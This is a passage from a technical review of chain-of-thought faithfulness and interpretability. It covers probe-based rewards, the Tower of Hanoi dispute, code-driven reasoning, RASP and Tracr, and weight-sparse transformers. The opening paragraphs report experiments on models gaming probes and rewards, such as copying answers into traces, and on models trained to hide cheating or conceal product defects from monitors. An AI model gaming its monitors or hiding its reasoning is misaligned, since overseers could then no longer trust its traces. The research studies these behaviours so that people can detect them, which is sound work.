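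Hong and colleagues repeated their evaluation with the second tools, which they had not used in training. The scores still rose, which is evidence that the gains did not come only from gaming the probe. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the method that did best when measured with the probe showed a smaller gain when measured with the second tool. For Qwen3 on two-step questions, the gain fell from 0.201 to 0.094. On reasoning models, gains were small even by the original kind of measure, at about 0.05 for Qwen3's full output.

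Training can also make an old probe unreliable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites one experiment in which reinforcement learning rotated the direction that a probe needed to read, so an old probe might fail even though a new one would work. In another experiment it cites, a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even though its score affected training, as long as no gradient passed through it.

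ProFIL avoids part of this problem because its probe reads a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can't lower the probe's score just by changing its own activations, so it has to change its text. Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming traces from each model without showing it the probe's scores. It rated 49% as faithful with ordinary training and 73% with ProFIL. They report that the frozen probe still separated theater from other reasoning perfectly after training. This is surprisingly good, since the probe scored 0.928 on new traces when they first trained it.

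A model can exploit the information reward by writing the answer in its trace, which makes its output predictable. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling the larger gpt-oss model during training that the evaluator favoured traces that made the answer predictable. The share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They conclude that gaming was rare, because a judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces. But a model can copy its answer without writing down why, so the increase in copying deserves more weight than the judge's figure.

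In later experiments, Anwar and colleagues removed copied answers from the traces and found that monitorability hardly changed. They also cut traces short to see how much the outcome depended on them. This dependence increased for the model that had hidden its cheating and for one trained to conceal product defects. It did not increase on three safety benchmarks, although monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. The traces on those benchmarks had become more consistent with the final answer, and fewer described a harmful plan that the model then didn't carry out.

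## Specifying the procedure outside the network

Hong and colleagues could reward a model for accurately reporting how it multiplied only because they knew which procedure to look for, and even then their probes made mistakes. A developer who writes the procedure down beforehand doesn't have to infer it. The developer can put it in the prompt, put it in ordinary code that calls the model, or have the model write a program for other software to run, but each option leaves something different unexplained.

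| Where the procedure is | What carries it out | What people can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model | The intended steps and the model's written version of them | Whether the network gets the answer from those steps |
| In ordinary code | The code, which asks the model small questions | Every step of the code and every answer from the model | How the model arrives at each small answer |
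| In a program the model writes | An interpreter or solver | The program and every value it computes | Why the model wrote that program |

### An algorithm in the prompt

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests models on short arithmetic procedures. One prompt gives *x* = 5 and *y* = 8. The model has to add them, multiply the sum by *y*, divide by *y*, subtract *y* and multiply by *y* again, writing down every value. A correct trace contains 13, 104, 13, 5 and 40. The whole procedure is equivalent to multiplying *x* by *y*, so a network could compute 5 × 8 directly and still write all five lines correctly. Software can check that the lines follow the procedure, but this doesn't show whether the network used them to compute the answer.

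It is less clear that a model can follow longer procedures at all. The best-known test uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each smaller stack is moved the same way. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

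In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for the complete list of moves. These two models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. Claude was almost perfect with 5 discs, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8. R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disc puzzles and almost none of the 9-disc ones.

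The researchers then added the algorithm to the prompt as pseudocode, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This surprised them, because carrying out a known algorithm should take much less work than discovering one.

However, the prompt only said the models could use the pseudocode, so they may not have followed it. They may also have known this famous algorithm already. Shojaee and colleagues answer the second objection with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap sides. Pseudocode didn't help there either, but it described a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. The models still had to find the solution, so this is a poor test of whether they can carry out known steps.

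### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the models' failures on the experiment's design, particularly the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the 1,023 moves for 10 discs take about 10,000 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well below 12 discs, but they may still have cut their answers short. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

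Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move came early, typically around move 100 of the 1,023. Running out of room can't explain an illegal move at that point. But small random mistakes can:

*chance of a perfect solution = (accuracy per move)^(number of moves)*

If a model gets 99% of its moves right, its first error comes around move 100 on average. It would solve 73% of 5-disc puzzles, 8% of 8-disc puzzles and almost no 10-disc puzzles. Accuracy would collapse even if the model kept following the algorithm. This calculation is too simple to fit Claude's results exactly, since Claude solved more than 73% of 5-disc puzzles and sometimes failed earlier with 12 discs than with 10.

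*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It shuffled the disc labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't work, and asked for only the first moves of a 10-disc solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and a model of accumulating random errors fitted the results. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a task that required no planning. Models had to look up words in a list and add the matching numbers to a running total. They were much more accurate at looking up or adding alone than at the combined task.

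Lawsen also found that some of the original puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, yet the evaluation counted models as failing these cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, and point out that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

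In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable river puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and restarted the model from each new position, but it still began to fail at around 8 discs. Long answers were therefore not the whole problem, although splitting up the solution doesn't reduce the number of moves the model must get right.

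### How newer models do

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to heuristics. But they also give the formula above, which predicts a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

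In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, showed the model only the current position and asked for one move per call. With up to 12 discs, o4-mini's chance of error on any single move was at most 8%. Voting works well at that rate, because the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only about 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with a 2025 breakthrough on the puzzle that used this approach.

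Voting fails on Checkers Jumping, where a few moves account for most of the errors. Once the puzzle had 12 checkers on each side, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote tends to pick the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model look eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagreed. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves.

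Models given the same strategy in the prompt mostly had difficulty with different moves, so a reader couldn't predict from the strategy where a particular model would go wrong.

Models can follow much longer procedures when tools do the arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model carried out MD5, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. MD5 has 64 rounds, and each depends on the one before. The model chose every tool call and copied four numbers from round to round. The paper concludes that a model can direct a long, exact procedure from start to finish by itself, given the right context. The tool calls also reliably record which operations took place, because software outside the network performed them.

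### Correct designs that models abandon

Models may also fail because they stop following a procedure that would have worked. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,000 problems covering 27 algorithms. Each prompt named the algorithm to use but didn't give its steps. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 92% on a category that included recursion and simple searches, but 49% on one made up largely of dynamic programming, which fills in a table of answers to smaller versions of the problem.

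Among the wrong answers, Sun and colleagues found cases where the model designed a correct algorithm and then abandoned it. In their example, the model defines a table and starts filling it in, then writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution" and starts over. Someone who read only the design would think the answer came from that algorithm, but the model never finished running it.

They suggest that reinforcement learning is responsible. Filling in a table requires writing long runs of highly predictable tokens, such as numbers and brackets, and they argue that this training discourages predictable text. Their evidence is that such tokens cluster around words like "wait", which is only a correlation. The 32,000-token limit on answers may also have lowered accuracy on the problems with the largest tables.

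### Code that asks the model for judgements

In *Verbalized Algorithms*, Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025) run the algorithm in ordinary code, so the model can't depart from it, and use the model only for questions that the code can't answer. One of their tasks is to sort product reviews from least to most favourable. The sorting code compares the reviews in pairs, and for each pair the model is asked whether review X is more favourable than review Y and may answer only yes or no.

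Suppose there are four reviews (the examples are invented):

- A: "Broke after a day."
- B: "Fine, but short."
- C: "Good fun."
- D: "Best game I own."

The code starts with two pairs, C with A and D with B. It uses one question per pair to order them as A, C and B, D. To merge the pairs, the code compares the first remaining review in each. A is less favourable than B, so A goes first. B is less favourable than C, so B is next. C is less favourable than D, so C is third and D is last. The code needed five questions and never compared A with D, because it had already placed A below B and B below D.

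The real test used reviews of 30 video-game products. For each product, the code sorted 25 reviews, five for each star rating, and Lall and colleagues compared the resulting order with the star ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. In a list without ties, a score of 0.58 would mean that about 79% of pairs of reviews were in the right order.

| Method | Small model (1.7 billion weights) | Larger model (32 billion weights) |
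|---|---|---|
| The model writes the whole sorted list | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The model scores each review separately, and code sorts the scores | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Code sorts, and the model compares pairs | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a majority vote of three answers | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The small model did better with the sorting code than the larger one did without it. When the larger model wrote the list itself, it left out an average of 2.75 of the 25 reviews, an error the code can't make. But the sorting algorithm mainly helped the weaker model, because for the larger one, scoring each review separately was almost as accurate as pairwise comparisons with voting and took about one-eighteenth of the time.

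This arrangement makes errors easy to locate. Someone who thinks B is in the wrong place can look up the comparisons that put it there and overrule one. But the record contains only a yes or a no for each comparison. The models had their reasoning mode on, so each comparison also had a trace, which may be as unfaithful as any other.

The code guarantees a correct order only if the model's answers are correct. The code never had the model compare A and D directly, so it could not detect whether the model would have rated A above D, contradicting its other answers. A majority vote corrects random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer reviews. In later experiments on sorting texts into groups, Lall and colleagues asked each question with the items in different orders and averaged the results, which sometimes doubled accuracy. The model's judgements must have depended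 partly on the order of the items, which the algorithm could not have revealed.

### Programs that the model writes

For many tasks, nobody has written the code in advance, but the model may be able to write it. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data and that using tools doesn't test reasoning. They may be right, but the models could still state the algorithm, and an interpreter could carry it out more reliably than the models could.

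Researchers developed this division of labour in 2022 and 2023. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (Anantharangachar, 2026) cites program-aided reasoning and Program-of-Thought prompting as early examples. Faithful CoT (2023) explicitly aimed at faithfulness. Its model translates a question into a program, and a deterministic solver runs the program to get the answer.

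If a model writes Euclid's algorithm as a program for 1071 and 462, the interpreter computes 147 on the way to 21. Changing 462 to 463 in the program changes the answer to 1. We can therefore know, without examining the network, that the written steps match the computation and that the answer depends on them. But this guarantee is of little use if the model worked out the answer first and then put it in the program, because even a program that only prints "21" produces its answer when it runs.

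*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) requires an executable explanation to list operations on named variables without revealing any intermediate value or the final answer. A separate verifier receives the explanation without the original question and tries to recover the answer. The verifier uses GPT-4o-mini to interpret the steps, along with calculators and other conventional software.

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o-mini answered 186 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, and the verifier recovered 182 of those answers from the explanations. The table shows this rate averaged over four ways of prompting.

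| Questions | Correct answers that the verifier recovered |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 95.4% |
| Predicting what code will do | 94.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 85.8% |
| Mixed hard reasoning tasks | 68.2% |
| Questions that combine facts from several articles | 38.5% |

Yang explains the low figure in the last row by noting that these questions need outside facts, which a list of operations doesn't contain.

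The high figures show that an explanation is complete enough to reproduce the answer, but not that the original model followed it, because another valid method would pass equally well. Yang also calls an explanation trustworthy only if it leads to the correct answer, so an accurate explanation of a wrong answer would fail. Part of the verifier is a language model, so the execution isn't fully transparent.

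Anantharangachar proposes stricter checks. The system first assigns a problem to a family of theorems, then selects the objects, states and operations that belong to that family. Every operation has preconditions and effects:

*new state = (old state − removed facts) + added facts*

The software checks each operation against a contract, which lists conditions that must hold before and after it. For Euclid's algorithm, a contract might require that the divisor isn't zero and that the new remainder is smaller than the divisor. Rerunning the recorded operations must produce the same final state.

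The system also records which stage failed. It was highly reliable at choosing a theorem family and a set of operations. The main difficulties were turning the problem into concrete states and satisfying the conditions on them. Lall and colleagues expected such difficulties because everyday language is vague and models often translate it into formal language inaccurately. A run can satisfy every contract and still solve the wrong problem if the system misread the question.

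### How much a written procedure explains

The argument for specifying the procedure outside the network is that people know how the system reached its answer, because they can read the procedure the system ran to produce it.

People can usually read the procedure, but they may still not understand the result. All 64 rounds of MD5 are public, yet the only practical way to learn a file's fingerprint is to run them.

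If separate software runs the program and returns the output directly, the answer comes from running the procedure. If the software passes the output back to the model, which then writes the final answer, only the output is guaranteed to come from the procedure, and someone has to check that the final answer matches it. If the procedure is in the prompt, there is no guarantee that the network followed it, since it may have computed 5 × 8 directly.

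Even when both premises hold, the conclusion depends on a third, that nothing outside the procedure shaped the answer. Suppose a model writes a program to rank university applicants that gives two points for rowing. Anyone can read the rule and confirm that it determined the ranking. But the model may have included it because the user mentioned being a rower, and reading the program wouldn't reveal that. An experimenter can still use the hint test by removing the remark, having the model write the program again several times, and checking whether the points for rowing disappear.

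A program that explains one answer may also not show how the model will reach the next. A developer who always uses the same sorting code knows how it will process a new list, but a model that writes a new program for each question may find one greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm and another with prime factors. Yang partly addresses this by varying the details of a question and recording which steps still work. Using these records reduced the error in predicting success on similar mathematics problems from 4.63 to 0.85, though the test covered only five groups of problems. A developer could instead approve one program and reuse it, but this works only for tasks that someone foresaw.

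How much stays hidden also depends on what the code can do without the model. In the Tower of Hanoi, code can choose every move, so the system doesn't need a language model. When the task is to sort reviews, the code only orders them according to the model's judgements. A customer who disputes the result will probably want to know why the model found one review more favourable than another, and the sorting code doesn't show that.

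## Building the procedure into the network

A developer can also put a procedure into the network's weights, so that a forward pass carries it out without outside code. The developer can write a program and convert it into weights, or restrict a network during training so that software can convert what it learns into a program. Either way, researchers need a language that describes what a transformer can do.

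### RASP, a programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer layer. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, counted from 0. It can change each item in a sequence separately, for example by adding 1 to every number. This matches the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Two other operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions, as attention does.

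Select compares two sequences and produces a grid of true and false values, which records the positions that each position will draw on. Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. If there is only one, aggregate copies its value. Reversing a word takes two lines:

*flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, =)*

*reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)*

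For the word "hey", the length is 3, and the program does the following:

| Position | Token | Position it selects (3 − position − 1) | Token it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h | 2 | y |
| 1 | e | 1 | e |
| 2 | y | 0 | h |

The result is "yeh". The program also has to compute the word's length. It puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, averages over the whole word to get 1/3, and inverts that to get 3. It has to do this before the reversal, so it needs two layers, however long the word is.

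Position 0 copies a letter that comes after it, which a language model can't do because its positions can't attend to later tokens. RASP describes transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant called RASP-L, in which each position can select only itself and earlier positions.

RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also requires a programmer who knows the procedure. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody could write one in any programming language.

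### Tracr and networks with a known algorithm

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a program that calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first works out how the program's operations depend on one another and which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation separately. The check for whether a token is "x" becomes a small group of neurons, and the averaging becomes an attention head. Tracr arranges these pieces in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, gives every variable its own place in the activations, and fills in the weights. The finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the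 token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

Researchers therefore know what each number means and what should happen if they change it, so they can use such a network to check interpretability methods. For example, if a method finds no carry in a trained network, a researcher could compile one addition program that uses a carry and another that doesn't, then see whether the method distinguishes them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes two collections that could support such tests, one with 86 compiled programs and another with 121 programs that GPT-4 wrote.

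Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, which often store several features in overlapping directions (superposition). Failing on a compiled network is therefore a serious problem for a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a trained network. To make the test harder, Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored other, less important ones in superposition.

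In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test case that handles ordinary language. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at each token. Most of the neurons seem to respond to something a person can name, such as loud noises. They then tested whether two interpretability tools, a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, could recover the directions that the neurons write to. The autoencoder breaks a layer's output into a few features. The transcoder learns to predict the output from the layer's input, much like the component that Anthropic used to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

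The transcoder scored 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The test somewhat favours the transcoder, because it has nearly the same structure as the layer it imitates. Even with that advantage, its features only partly matched the real neurons, which is a reason for caution in using transcoders on networks that researchers don't already understand.

### Training a network that converts to code

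With a compiled network, a person has already solved the problem. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead let training find the solution, but allowed only networks that software can convert into Python. Every variable in these networks has its own place in the activations. Each attention head compares two variables by a fixed rule and usually copies a value from a single position, though some heads count matches. The rest of each layer is a lookup table with two inputs.

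These restrictions make training difficult because ordinary training adjusts weights by small amounts, while a head must take one variable or another. Friedman and colleagues therefore start with weighted mixtures of the options and gradually sharpen them until each is effectively a single choice.

Friedman and colleagues tried seven tasks, such as sorting and reversing, on sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for checking brackets. The trained programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five of the tasks. With longer sequences and more symbols, they fell further behind ordinary transformers, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, since they could often hand-write a perfect program that training had failed to find.

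The programs also don't look like code a person would write. A program that sorts short lists is about 300 lines long, not counting a table of weights. If the list contains a 1, one of its attention heads makes 1 more likely near the beginning of the answer. Later in the answer, the head does the same with 4. This works well enough on short lists of small numbers, but it looks more like Llama's "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic than a textbook sorting method.

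Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined what people gain from having the code. One program replaced each number in a list with the number of times it appeared, and it got every test list right. But a search for errors found that, given a list of seven 4s, it answered 6 at every position. The code showed that the program had counted the 4s correctly, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no training example had needed it. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained the network five times. All five versions then got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

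The code was less helpful with a program that lists numbers from most to least common. The program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to how the program used its count of the 4s, which was correct. It multiplied the count by a learned weight for each possible answer, which lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 but the score for 4 by only 1.4.

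That explains one error precisely. But the program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its overall ranking method. People can read every line of a program and follow any single run without understanding its algorithm.

More restrictive networks can give shorter programs. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose activations are a list of separate numbers. Its attention heads only copy numbers, and each small unit of arithmetic usually takes two numbers as input. Software then searches for a simple formula, such as twice the first number plus the second, that reproduces each unit's outputs.

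### Extracting programs from ordinary networks

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers they had trained in the usual way. They first translated the network into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace the one that rescales the activations. But the translated program needs a separate variable for every route through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the network's depth.

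They then remove the parts that make little difference to the output and replace others with simple standard operations. They consider the extraction successful if the shortened program gives the same complete response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For a four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count each character and pick the one with the highest count.

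Extraction worked mainly on networks that had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On tasks such as copying and sorting, they could extract programs from the networks that handled the longer inputs, but not from those that failed on them. On simple artificial languages, they extracted programs from 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and none of the 3 that didn't. This fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. It also suggests that extraction will fail on networks that rely on many special cases, as language models seem to do for arithmetic.

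### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried a looser restriction that makes the network's connections easier to trace, though it doesn't produce a program. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, ending with about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

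They then tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Deleting the circuits severely damaged performance, so the models depended on them.

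Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. As they expected, the model often closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size.

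With the same total number of weights, sparser models predicted text less well. Making the models larger made up for some of this, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge.

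The search for small circuits can also give misleading results. A LessWrong post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for choosing the correct pronoun.

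In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits apparently did this, because they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it must have used another method. The post removed parts by setting them to zero, which may be less reliable than setting them to their averages, as OpenAI did. It attributes the failures to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

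Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to resemble its signal for single ones. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They present this as a preliminary result.

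### How far these methods reach

| Work | Network | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Compiled from a program | Counting, sorting and checking brackets |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 5 layers, with 8 active neurons in each | Continuing simple children's stories |
| Friedman and colleagues | 1 to 3 restricted layers | Sequences of up to 16 tokens, and finding names in sentences of up to 32 words |
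| Huang and colleagues | 1 to 4 ordinary layers | Copying, sorting and artificial languages, up to 150 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Choosing between two next tokens in Python code |

None of these networks is a reasoning model. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model has 32 billion weights, roughly a thousand times the number of nonzero weights in the sparse models, and its traces can run to thousands of tokens. Eberle and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper on AlgEval that RASP remains "inapplicable to understanding real world generative AI", because it deals with what people could build in minimal settings.

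Program extraction has since weakened this objection a little, because it works on networks that nobody designed to match a program. But Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied. They think language models more likely contain small programs for particular tasks. One candidate is an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers have found this pattern in real language models, and it matches a program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a network trained to copy text.

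A better defence of the small networks is that researchers can use them to test their tools, even if nobody can scale the networks up. The claim that a reasoning model did not compute a number it wrote down usually depends on a probe or an intervention. Researchers can measure how often such a tool is wrong only on networks whose computation they already know. The error rates will be more informative the closer those networks are to language models, so building networks that handle ordinary text and have realistic weights matters more here than compiling more programs.

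### From one forward pass to a whole trace

All these methods describe a single forward pass, but a reasoning model runs thousands of passes to produce one answer. In some cases, a program for one pass is enough to explain the whole procedure. Huang and colleagues' sorting network reads 10, 15, 4, 9 and writes 4, 9, 10, 15, one number per pass. In each pass, the extracted program finds the smallest number larger than the last one written. If there isn't one, it ends the list. This rule explains why the finished list is in order.

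A reasoning model may be more like a general-purpose computer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes out its steps can simulate a Turing machine. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape. If a transformer simulated one of these, a readable program for a single pass would be the same whether the machine was sorting numbers or finding a greatest common divisor. We would have to read the text to learn which algorithm it was running. A plan near the beginning of a reasoning model's trace could similarly direct thousands of later passes.

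A program for one pass would still help test whether the trace is faithful. When a model writes 1,716 as the product of 39 and 44, the program would show whether that pass added the written 156 and 1,560 or recalled the answer. Because the program would compute the probability of every possible next token from the text so far, it would also contain the rule for choosing the next step, which a list of algorithmic primitives lacks. But that rule could be scattered across an enormous program. To find out when a model stops looking for a shorter route, a researcher might have to follow many passes and work out a simpler description of what they do together.

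The program would also need to be extremely accurate, because small errors add up over a long trace as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. With independent errors and 99.9% accuracy per token, it would reproduce a trace of 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time. Researchers could stop the errors from building up by having the program predict each token from the model's actual trace up to that point, but it might still get the important tokens wrong. Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave a base model nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning by replacing about 4% of its tokens. A program that matched the trained model's first choice 96% of the time could therefore miss almost everything that reasoning training had added.
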